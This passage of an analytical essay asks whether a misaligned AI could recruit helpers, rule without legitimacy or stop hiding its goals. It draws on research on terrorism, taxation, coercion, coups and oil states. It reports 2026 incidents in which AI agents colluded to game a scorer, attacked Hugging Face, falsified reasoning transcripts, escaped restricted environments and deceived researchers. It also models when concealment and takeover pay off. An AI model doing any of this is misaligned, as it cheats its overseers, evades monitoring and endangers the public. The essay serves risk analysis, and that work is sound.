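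A secret group can't easily find more recruits by changing people's minds. A charity can spend months winning over a doubter, but Hegghammer notes that a terrorist recruiter distrusts anyone who needs a lot of persuading. He also cites Jeremy Weinstein's argument that well-funded rebel groups attract more recruits than poor groups do, but that these recruits are less committed.

### When opposition keeps members in

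Opposition can make members less likely to leave by worsening their alternatives. Suppose a teacher belongs to a banned party but plans to quit because she would prefer an ordinary career. Then a newspaper names her as a member, and no school will hire her. She stays because her remaining options outside the party are worse than membership.

Opposition can also leave a group with more committed members. Someone who joins despite the risk of prison probably cares a lot about the cause, and people who have faced danger together may be reluctant to let each other down. A group of 50 such people might get more done than 200 who joined because it was easy. Their commitment partly makes up for the recruits the group lost, but only for work that 50 people can do.

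The authorities can weaken this bond by making it easier to leave. If they offer the teacher her job back in return for names, life outside the party is worth 60 to her again, and she has a reason to inform on other members. The Saudi government used its interviews with captured militants partly to encourage others to defect. It is hard to tell how often opposition strengthens a group overall, because the groups that survive it are much easier to study than those that fall apart.

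### Copies and other AIs

An AI system could avoid many of these difficulties by recruiting copies of itself. A copy needs computing power but no wages, and if it has the same goal as the original, it doesn't need to be persuaded. But copies can have different goals. If two companies use the same model to bid for a contract, each copy may try to win it for its own client.

Copies also have the same weaknesses. If developers catch one copy plotting, they have good reason to suspect all the others, whereas a human informer can betray only the people he knows about.

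The best evidence on whether AI agents will join forces comes from July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of them, based on several models, on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal store, and some discovered they could leave each other messages there.

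OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

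The agents with impossible tasks were all trying to get a pass from the automated scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they believed, apparently wrongly, that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained by cheating, so they looked for a way to fool it. Wijk and colleagues think the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

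One agent became the main coordinator. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on to others. It couldn't pay recruits but didn't need to, because a reliable way to fool the scorer would help every agent with an impossible task.

Some agents went further and took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn from the result. Some of these agents may have had little to lose, because they had already seen a flag that the others had worked out and believed the scorer would disqualify them for it. Their participation may therefore show less of the commitment that a human recruiter hopes to find than it appears to.

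It is unclear why the other 500 or so agents on the board did not join the attack. Many of them may not have been using the board on the afternoon of 11 July, since most of the agents using it then were taking part. At least one agent refused after concluding that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets.

The figure of 700 out of 1,200 is therefore a poor guide to how many AI agents in general would join such an attack. Most of the agents OpenAI launched never appeared on the board. Those that found it had usually received an impossible task and were already looking for a way to cheat, which made them, like the welders who don't mind making landmines, the easiest to recruit.

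The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity.

The shared task is an even bigger reason for caution. The agents were like students who have all received the same impossible exam and decide to break into the examiner's office together. Ideological recruiters have to get people to work for a goal they don't already have, or to risk far more for one they do. The incident shows that AI agents can organise on a large scale when cheating would help all of them, but it is weak evidence about whether a misaligned AI could win over AIs that want something else. The same limit applies to AISI's test, in which an agent left messages for others on the same challenge.

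An AI that tries to recruit others also risks being exposed by informers. Developers could post messages that look like invitations from other agents and see who replies. If 1 per cent of the messages on a board came from developers, an agent that answered 50 messages would have the same 40 per cent chance of being caught as the group that admitted 50 unchecked recruits. A human recruiter can keep his thoughts private, but an AI's reasoning may be recorded. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. The agents had researched ways to tamper with these records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators checked contained some false entries, all on a small scale.

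### Hired help and human supporters

An AI that needs people can hire them without telling them what the work is for. Burbano's larger experiment suggests how easy this can be. In it, 500 people signed up for a short job with a company she had made up, and did harmless work for 25 cents. An AI with money could recruit people in the same way for a harmful project, and it would pay only the ordinary wage because workers can't charge extra for a goal they don't know about.

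Hiding a job's purpose from the people hired to do it works best when the job makes sense on its own. A courier can deliver a box of laboratory equipment without knowing who will use it, but a chemist who has to choose the equipment will want to know what it is for. The AI would avoid paying extra for work that people find objectionable, but it would have to keep the purpose secret, which gets harder with every contractor who might guess it.

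An AI could also try to persuade people to support it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An AI that can talk to a million people needs to convince only a few of them. But donating takes only a minute, and someone who donates to a cause won't necessarily take a job, keep a secret or break the law for it.

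Some people have already campaigned on behalf of an AI system. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o and protested online, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. There is no sign that GPT-4o organised the protests or had a hidden goal, so the protesters were more like customers defending a favourite product than recruits to a cause.

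The protests show that an AI can have supporters who make withdrawing it harder, even if it hasn't paid or recruited them. A misaligned AI that people liked could benefit from the same loyalty while it hid its goal. But its supporters would be loyal because they were mistaken about the system, and it could lose many of them when they learned its goal.

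## Ruling or operating without legitimacy

A ruler needs obedience not only from recruits, who chose to join his organisation, but also from people who never chose to deal with him. Once these people stop believing in his right to power, he has to spend more to get the same result. For example, a residents' association chair who has lost the owners' trust has to pay for solicitor's letters as well as the roof repairs.

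In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the philosopher David Hume asked how a few people manage to govern so many. He reasoned that the governed could always overpower their ruler, so the ruler must depend on what they believe. This applies even to tyrants. A Roman emperor might drive ordinary subjects like animals, Hume wrote, but he had to lead his own guards by their opinion.

The opinion that keeps a ruler in power doesn't have to be approval. Some people obey because they think government is useful, and others because they think the ruler has a right to power. Hume also noticed that one man's strength doesn't reach far, so a tyrant is frightening mainly because each subject expects the others to obey him. A ruler whom everybody secretly hates can therefore stay in power as long as nobody knows how many others hate him too.

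In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi describes taxpaying as "quasi-voluntary" compliance, because people choose to pay but the state will punish those it catches evading. Levi argues that people keep paying as long as they believe the government is keeping its side of the bargain and other taxpayers are keeping theirs. A plumber who thinks every other plumber works for cash will feel foolish declaring his own income, even if he approves of what the taxes pay for.

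Some states have raised revenue without much consent from the people they taxed. The Roman Republic auctioned the right to collect certain taxes to private companies, which paid in advance and kept what they collected. This gave Rome its money without running a tax service, but it also gave the companies a strong incentive to take as much as they could from people in the provinces.

### How much watching people need

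An illustration shows how a sense of obligation reduces the need for enforcement. Write c for the chance that the authorities catch someone who disobeys, P for the penalty, D for the strength of her feeling that she ought to obey, and G for what she would gain by disobeying. She obeys when

cP + D ≥ G.

Suppose breaking a rule brings a gain of 10 and the penalty is 50. Someone who feels no obligation to obey will do so only if the chance of detection is at least 20 per cent. For someone whose sense of obligation is worth 6, an 8 per cent chance is enough, because the expected penalty only has to offset the remaining 4.

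| Felt obligation | Chance of detection needed | Random checks needed on 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| −6 (she would enjoy defying the ruler) | 32% | 320 |
| 0 | 20% | 200 |
| 6 | 8% | 80 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

A ruler could raise the penalty instead. With a penalty of 125, an 8 per cent chance of detection would deter even people who feel no obligation. But harsh penalties make mistakes worse, and the people who have to impose them may refuse. In eighteenth-century England, juries often valued stolen goods below their real worth so that the thief wouldn't hang.

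A sense of obligation also makes disobedience less likely to spread. Suppose the police in a town of 10,000 can catch at most 400 offenders. If 1,000 people disobey, each has a 40 per cent chance of punishment, which is enough to deter everyone else. If 2,500 disobey, the chance falls to 16 per cent, and anyone who was obeying only out of fear is better off disobeying too. If the others also felt an obligation to obey worth 6, they would keep obeying until more than 5,000 people were disobeying.

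Enforcement can weaken the sense of obligation it is supposed to replace. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, warn that threats can undermine people's own commitment to rules and authorities. *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports that when some Israeli nurseries began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, and they kept doing so after the nurseries dropped the fine. The fine was small, so a much larger one might have worked. In the illustration, a crackdown that raises detection from 8 to 12 per cent but lowers felt obligation from 6 to 2 reduces the total deterrent from 10 (0.08 × 50 + 6) to 8 (0.12 × 50 + 2), so some people who used to obey now disobey.

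### Whether belief in legitimacy makes people obey

The best-known measurements come from Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Interviewers telephoned 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984 and asked how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. They also asked what people thought of the police and courts, and how likely they thought punishment was. A year later they interviewed 804 of the same people again, which let Tyler compare changes in their views with changes in their behaviour. People who considered the authorities legitimate said they broke the law less often.

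In a later summary, *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler writes that legitimacy and people's own morality both influenced compliance. The book gives morality more weight. People's morality helps unpopular rulers, because someone who thinks shoplifting is wrong won't do it whoever is in power. A ruler gains more from legitimacy when he wants people to do something they don't already feel morally obliged to do, such as paying a new tax.

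Tyler's interviews can't show that legitimacy caused the obedience. Someone whose parents taught him to respect rules may admire the police and also drive slowly, and someone who gets a speeding ticket may think less of the police because of it. People who want to seem respectable may also hide their offences from interviewers. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep reviewed the research on fair treatment by the police in *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017) and concluded that nobody had yet shown that such treatment makes people obey the law.

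David Weisburd and colleagues tested this with an experiment in 2022. In three American cities, they gave some police officers 40 hours of training in treating people fairly, then sent officers to 120 high-crime places. Recorded crime fell by 14 per cent where the trained officers worked, relative to the other places, and residents there were less likely to think that the police harassed people. But residents' views of the police's legitimacy did not differ significantly. Fairer policing may well have reduced crime, but apparently not by making residents see the police as more legitimate.

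Danish tax records give more reason to doubt that legitimacy makes people pay. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), by Henrik Kleven and colleagues, studied more than 40,000 taxpayers, half of whom had their returns audited thoroughly. The auditors found almost no evasion on income that employers and banks report to the tax office, but substantial evasion on income that people report themselves, even though Denmark is one of the most trusting countries in the world. Much of Denmark's success in collecting tax seems to come from making evasion difficult. Legitimacy may still help indirectly, because the system needs employers who are willing to report what they pay.

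### When force pays

Watching people takes workers away from producing things. In *Guard Labor*, Bowles and Jayadev (2004) define guard labour as people who enforce contracts and protect property and power, including police, soldiers, security guards and workplace supervisors. By their broadest measure, it had grown to about a quarter of the American labour force by the early 2000s. In *Guard labor*, Jayadev and Bowles (2006) also found that countries with more guard labour tended to have greater inequality, more political conflict and less legitimate governments.

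These are only correlations, and the definition is very broad. It includes a supervisor who stops a warehouse crew from slacking, even though she may spend most of her day sorting out deliveries. Vincent Geloso and Vadim Kufenko (2017) also argue that drug prohibition explains part of the pattern, since enforcing it requires police and creates crime that people pay to protect themselves from.

A ruler or employer may gain more from using force than he spends on it, even if force is expensive. Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky model when this happens in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). In their model, an employer can spend money on force to make refusing a job worse for a worker, which lets him get more effort from her for less pay. He can profit even though she loses more than he gains.

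In a simpler example, a plantation worker produces sugar worth 20, and the owner would have to pay a free worker 14, which would leave him 6. If he instead spent 3 on guards to frighten her into working for 6, he would keep 20 − 6 − 3 = 11. But if she broke tools and worked carelessly, so that she produced sugar worth only 14, he would keep 5, which is less than the 6 he would keep by paying her a free worker's wage.

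How well coercion works therefore depends heavily on the kind of work. An overseer can easily see how fast someone digs a ditch, but may not discover until the following year that a worker has pruned a vine badly. The economic historian Stefano Fenoaltea argued in 1984 that punishment suits work that needs effort, while rewards suit work that needs care. Acemoglu and Wolitzky add that coercion is less viable in jobs where workers must invest in skills specific to their employer. They also find that workers with better alternatives face less coercion.

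Coercing a whole country can be profitable too. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman concluded that ruthless conquerors could extract a great deal from industrial economies whose people resented them, despite the risk of strikes and sabotage. Later estimates by Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White put France's payments to Nazi Germany at over a third of French output in 1941 and over half in 1943.

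Liberman argues that modern economies are in some ways easier for an occupier to exploit. They produce far more than people need to survive, and good transport and communications help a small force control a large population. Refusing to cooperate is also hard to sustain. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, German miners and railwaymen refused to work, and the German government printed money to support them. By September the currency had collapsed, and the government called off the resistance.

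The French case is weaker evidence for the effectiveness of force alone than it seems. Germany left a French government in place, and French officials and police did much of the work of running the country. Many people obeyed those officials because they still saw them as their own government, so Germany benefited from legitimacy it lacked itself. The occupation also lasted only four years, and taking half of what a country produces leaves little for repairing machines. Stephen Brooks argued in 1999 that conquest would be less profitable in economies that depend on specialised knowledge and international supply chains, because an invader can't easily seize either.

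### When large numbers stop obeying

Hume's argument implies that rulers should fall when enough people withdraw their obedience. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tested something close to this in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), using data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Campaigns that were mainly nonviolent succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for violent ones.

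Chenoweth and Stephan explain the difference mostly by campaign size. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 active members, four times as many as the average violent one. Of the 25 largest campaigns, 20 were nonviolent, and 14 of those succeeded. A large and varied crowd is more likely to include relatives and neighbours of the police and soldiers ordered to stop it. In Serbia in 2000, police let demonstrators into the parliament building in Belgrade instead of shooting them, and President Milošević resigned the next day.

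Large crowds may also gather because a government is already weak, in which case their size is partly a result of that weakness. Other researchers dispute the coding. Fabrice Lehoucq, in *Does Nonviolence Work?* (2016), checked the Central American cases and found errors in how Chenoweth and Stephan classified them. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that they missed many campaigns and counted some as nonviolent that included riots. In his version of the data, campaigns with some unarmed violence did at least as well as peaceful ones. These criticisms weaken the case for nonviolence more than the case for large numbers, because a riot also needs many people who have stopped obeying.

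Rulers have become harder to remove. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reports that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 65 per cent of the time in the 1990s but less than 34 per cent of the time after 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at about 8 per cent. Nonviolent campaigns had also shrunk. Average participation at a campaign's peak fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent. Chenoweth thinks recent movements have relied too heavily on street demonstrations, which, unlike long strikes, don't deprive a ruler of things he needs. Chenoweth also thinks governments have learned how to divide movements.

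### Rulers who manufacture approval

A ruler can also try to win approval by misleading people. Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman, in *Informational Autocrats* (2019), argue that many recent dictators stay in power by convincing the public that they are competent. These dictators control the news, hold elections they expect to win, and buy off or silence the educated minority who know what is really happening. They use less open violence than earlier dictators, partly because mass arrests would suggest that something was wrong.

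Approval in a dictatorship is hard to measure because people may be afraid to answer honestly. Timothy Frye and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in Russia in 2015. They showed some people a list of politicians and asked only how many they supported. Others got the same list with Vladimir Putin added, so the difference between the two averages estimated his support without anyone having to say whether they supported him. The estimate was about 80 per cent, compared with nearly 90 per cent when interviewers asked directly. Later surveys, which ran until mid-2022, gave a much less clear result.

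Approval won through propaganda, if genuine, saves a ruler as much enforcement as honestly earned approval. In the illustration, propaganda that raises felt obligation from 0 to 6 cuts the number of checks from 200 to 80. But the ruler has to pay for the propaganda and keep the truth hidden, so he replaces the burden of lost legitimacy with the burden of concealment. He can also lose the approval suddenly, because a television station can hide a stolen election more easily than empty shop shelves.

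### Permission to run an AI

AI systems don't currently govern anyone, but they depend on people's permission to act, which is the closest thing they have to legitimacy. Engineers decide whether a model may run, execute code or connect to the internet, and users decide how closely to check its work. In the second half of 2026, developers repeatedly withdrew some of this permission.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes how the company then decided one workload at a time what could safely resume. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.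 Its largest planned training run was still on hold when the paper was published.

Models that got their tools back had to work under closer supervision. Automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If those systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use, although this varies widely. On a fixed computing budget, that would leave about 83 per cent (1 / 1.2) for the work itself. The monitoring is a kind of guard labour, and it applies to well-behaved models too.

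Anthropic imposed similar restrictions after its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside cyber security tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk training environments. By 31 August it had resumed most of the training, though some environments still needed manual review. Anthropic had started looking for such incidents because OpenAI disclosed misconduct by its own models, so that misconduct also led to restrictions on Claude.

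OpenAI paused training again in September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents on federal websites, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) links the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and OpenAI used it to have AI agents search for ways out of their restricted environments. The agents found several, which the company says it fixed. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and barred the models from the internet.

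In late September, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that the model had reportedly tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so it lost less than two months, while GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public. If the cancelled model had any goals of its own, they could advance only if its successor happened to share them.

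Developers imposed the restrictions in August and September because of what their models had done, and none reported proof of a hidden goal. In a later assessment of four break-ins, Anthropic found no evidence that its models had goals beyond the tasks it had given them, or had tried to evade oversight. It attributed the break-ins to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model explained away signs that it was on the real internet. Anthropic was judging its own models, but it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

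It is hard to tell what the models believed. During its attack, Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was more willing to admit it might have done harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. That looks more like concealment, although it doesn't show that the model had a hidden goal.

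These events are better evidence of what an AI loses by behaving badly than of what it loses by having a goal people reject. A schemer that did its work well and stayed within its instructions would have given its developers no reason to single it out. It would still have lost training time and access to tools whenever the developers restricted all their most capable models.

Withdrawing permission is also expensive for developers, which gives them a reason to restore it quickly. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Anthropic had resumed most of the paused training by the end of August, though its later investigation couldn't identify a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

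Developers don't always wait for misconduct, however. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, he described the six-week training delay as a proactive step, not a response to a particular danger. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained AI to research future models. Under a rule like that, even a schemer with a perfect record would have to wait.

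## What changes when an AI no longer needs human cooperation

OpenAI and Anthropic could restrict their models in 2026 because people ran the computers, supplied the electricity and could switch everything off. An AI that made its own chips and guarded its own power stations would lose much less if people rejected its goals. But concealment, lost cooperation or lost legitimacy could still be a problem for it.

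Losing people's cooperation stops mattering to an AI when it can get everything they offer just as easily without them. It can stop hiding its goals when people can no longer prevent it from pursuing them, even if it would still like their help. It can do without legitimacy when it doesn't need the public to obey it or human police and soldiers to enforce its orders.

Suppose an AI runs a chain of fully automated factories, but an air force could still destroy its data centres. It doesn't need workers, but it has a strong reason to hide a plan that people would hate. Another AI might run in bunkers that nobody can reach, but still need human engineers to make its chips. It can be open about what it wants, but it will then have to pay the engineers more or frighten them into working.

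### How much an AI would leave to people

Mohseni, whose model of AIs that hide their ability came up earlier, also models what happens as an AI becomes independent. People and the AI divide a fixed stock of resources, such as land and energy. If the AI doesn't care about people, how well they can do depends largely on three numbers:

- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its output that it would keep if people stopped cooperating. The rest, 1 − θ, is its dependence.
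- γ is the output the AI would lose if people fought back, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
- x_h is the share of resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI.

People might need only a small share of the resources, because AI could help them do more with it. In the version of the model that Mohseni uses for calculations, this share, x_h, is 1/s, where s is how many times as productive AI makes the resources people hold. If AI made them ten times as productive, people would need a tenth of the total.

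Suppose the AI would produce 100 with all the resources and full human cooperation, and its independence is 0.95. If it took everything and people stopped working, it would still produce 95. If it left people the tenth of the resources they need, it would keep their help but produce only 90. An AI that cares only about its own output would therefore take everything. It would give up at most 5 per cent of the resources to keep people's help.

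Now suppose people could destroy output worth 8 by fighting back. Taking everything would bring the AI only 87, so it does better by leaving people their tenth. In general, an AI that doesn't care about people will leave them as well off as before only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

In the example x_h is 0.1. The right-hand side is 0.05 if people can't fight back and 0.13 if they can.

Even when this condition holds, there may be no deal, because workers and the institutions around them need some minimum share of resources to keep functioning. If that minimum were 15 per cent, giving them that much would leave the AI with 85 per cent, which is less than the 87 per cent from fighting, so it would prefer to fight.

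Even with a deal that rests on the threat of a fight, the AI would be better off if people didn't exist. In the example, it would get 95 without them and gets at most 90 from the deal. The threat also weakens as the AI's output grows. If the AI's full output rises from 100 to 1,000 and people can still destroy only 8, γ falls to 0.008 and the right-hand side to 0.058. People would then lose their tenth, unless AI had also made them productive enough to manage with less. If their resources became twenty times as productive as before AI, they would need only 5 per cent, and a deal would be possible again.

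People can bargain with an AI that needs their work, but they won't necessarily get good terms. Mohseni shows that an AI with all the bargaining power would leave people only what keeps them working, or what they would have after refusing, whichever is better for them. Suppose 4 per cent of the resources is enough to keep people working, and they would be even worse off if they refused. Even if the AI could produce nothing without them and resources were ten times as productive as before, their payoff on Mohseni's scale would fall from 0.63 before AI to 0.33.

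The same arithmetic limits how much the AI can lose to opposition. If everyone refused to cooperate, its yearly output would fall from 100 to 95, so it can lose at most 1 − θ, or 5 per cent, from lost cooperation. If people also fought back, the loss would be 13 per cent. An opposed agent picks the response that reduces its output least, so unless it chooses badly, hiding its goal or using force can't leave it worse off than that. For a fully independent AI that people can't harm, the limit is zero.

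Mohseni assumes that an AI depends less on people as it becomes more capable, and that the harm people can do shrinks relative to the AI's output. He also assumes that the AI's bargaining power grows and that people lose more if bargaining fails. He gives reasons for these trends but doesn't derive them from the model. If new jobs that only people can do kept appearing, for example, the AI might always depend on people.

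### When hiding stops being worthwhile

Write C for everything the AI would lose by being open about a rejected goal, which in Mohseni's terms is 1 − θ + γ. If hiding costs H and carries a chance p of exposure, and exposure brings the full loss C, hiding is worthwhile when H + pC is less than C, or

C > H / (1 − p).

If hiding its goals takes 3 per cent of output (H) and the chance of exposure is one in five, the AI should hide them whenever C, the output it would lose by being open, is above 3.75 per cent. It therefore hides when C is 13 per cent. If C falls to 3 per cent because robots have replaced most human workers and people have lost most of their power to retaliate, the AI does better by being open.

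*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI cooperates, increasingly well as it gets smarter, then pursues its own aims without warning once it is strong enough. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of a chapter from the book, lists the stages. After the AI takes over the work of improving itself, it enters a covert phase, in which it prepares a plan while pretending to be nice. In the overt phase, it carries out the plan, and may begin by killing the people who could oppose it.

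An AI could cooperate for years before it has anything to hide. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years it does this by giving useful answers and earning money. Then it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would make him happier. If the sponsor could still stop it, it might keep the idea to itself until he couldn't. Its earlier good behaviour would have been genuine, but the sponsor could infer very little from it about what the AI would do next.

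Bostrom also describes an AI that doesn't mind being shut down because it expects a successor with a similar goal. It might malfunction in a way that leads its engineers to a reassuring but false conclusion, so that they trust the next system more. The prospect of shutdown might not deter such an AI, though it would deter one that needed to survive.

How soon an AI could stop concealing its goals depends on how much power its intelligence brings. Bostrom counts an ability such as hacking or strategy as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so being cleverer than any one person isn't enough. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the reading group quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He suggests that an AI might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not correspondingly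 more powerful. If he is right, an AI could be cleverer than its developers for years and still need to hide its goals from them.

### Institutions that stop needing people

In Bostrom's story one AI deceives everybody, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if no AI deceived anyone or tried to seize power. They think governments and economies serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because neither can function without people. In the United States, wages have made up about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. If AI did most of the work, fewer people would have wages to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what people want.

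Governments would also have less reason to listen to their citizens. If a town council got 90 per cent of its revenue from a data centre, a tax strike by every resident would take away only a tenth of its income, and the council could keep the streetlights on without giving in. National governments also need to keep their soldiers and police on side, which limits what they can do. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated surveillance and weapons to weaken that limit, and AI-drafted laws to make the legal system harder for ordinary people to use.

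AI workers would also help human organisations pursue goals that other people reject. The landmine factory could replace its reluctant welders with machines, and a strike would no longer stop production. Kulveit and colleagues list both effects among the ways people would lose influence over the economy. They think people might not notice this loss for some time, because the economy could grow quickly and most people could get richer.

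Voting may matter more than the argument implies. Governments don't need the labour of retired people, yet pensions are among the largest items of public spending in many rich democracies, partly because pensioners vote. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that elections bind a government only while officials, judges and soldiers are willing to enforce the result, and those are among the jobs they expect AI to take. Whether voting protects people therefore depends largely on whether they keep those jobs, whatever happens to the rest of the economy.

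*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Developers did pause work in 2026, but only for weeks at a time, and competition gave them strong reasons to resume.

### Coups with few human supporters

A small group of people could also use AI to take power quickly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that many coups have failed because the plotters needed other people's help, and that AI could remove this safeguard. In August 1991, the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after three days. Members of the KGB's Alpha unit had refused to storm the Russian parliament building, whereas robots loyal to the plotters would have done it.

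Davidson and colleagues worry about leaders who could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only them. They also worry that someone could build a secret loyalty into a model that the government or army later adopts, or keep the most powerful AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup.

AI would greatly reduce the number of people who had to know about a coup plot. If a general needs 500 officers and each has a 1 per cent chance of reporting him, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 per cent. If he needs only five engineers to tamper with the army's AI, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. The coup could also be much less popular, because five willing people are easier to find than 500.

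The plotters would still have to hide the model's secret loyalty, and an auditor who found it in one copy would have found it in all of them. Copies also tend to respond alike. When a general orders human soldiers to fire on a crowd, some may refuse and others obey, but if every robot runs a model that its developers have trained to refuse illegal orders, all of them may refuse. Davidson and colleagues recommend such training, along with audits for hidden loyalties and rules that prevent a few people from having sole access to the most capable systems. These measures would restore some of the resistance that human soldiers provided, but only if the people who run the AI can't disable the measures.

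### Governments that live on oil

Oil states offer a rough test of what happens when rulers need less from the people they govern. A government that gets its money from oil can lower taxes and worry less about whether taxpayers approve of it. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) used data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that states that exported more oil were more likely to be authoritarian, and that this held outside the Middle East too.

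He tested several explanations and found at least limited support for each. Governments with oil can use low taxes and favours to reduce demands for democracy, and can spend more on security forces that put down protests. Oil-based economic growth may also fail to bring the social changes that usually favour democracy. An independent AI, or a government that lived on AI profits, could use money and force in much the same way.

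Oil states differ from other countries in many ways, so the pattern doesn't prove that oil keeps dictators in power. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that earlier studies covered too few years and didn't properly allow for lasting differences between countries. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found no evidence that resources were bad for democracy.

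Andersen and Ross (2012) reanalyzed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered moves to democracy since about 1980. They think this is because foreign companies took much of the profit until governments in developing countries seized control of it in the 1970s.

The dispute has continued. Ross reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) and reported robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person on three measures of democracy and freedom. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning found that oil-rich countries in Latin America had been more democratic on average than their neighbours.

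If Andersen and Ross are right, whether the money from a country's new industry goes straight to the government matters more than how rich the industry is. AI profits spread among millions of shareholders would then leave a ruler more dependent on the public than profits from a company he controlled. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Norway is only one country, but it suggests that institutions built while a government still needs its citizens can survive when it no longer does.

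Even the richest oil state depends on people far more than a fully independent AI would. It needs engineers to run the wells, officials to hand out the money and soldiers to protect its rulers. Even if needing less tax only modestly changes how rulers treat the public, needing no soldiers could change it much more, and no country has ever been in that position.

### What AI still needs from people

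At the end of 2026, AI was nowhere near that position either. The most advanced AI chips came mainly from TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer with tens of thousands of employees. TSMC relied on machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, knew how to make. These skills are hard to move, even with money and government support. In 2023, TSMC delayed opening its first Arizona factory by a year because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and it flew in technicians from Taiwan.

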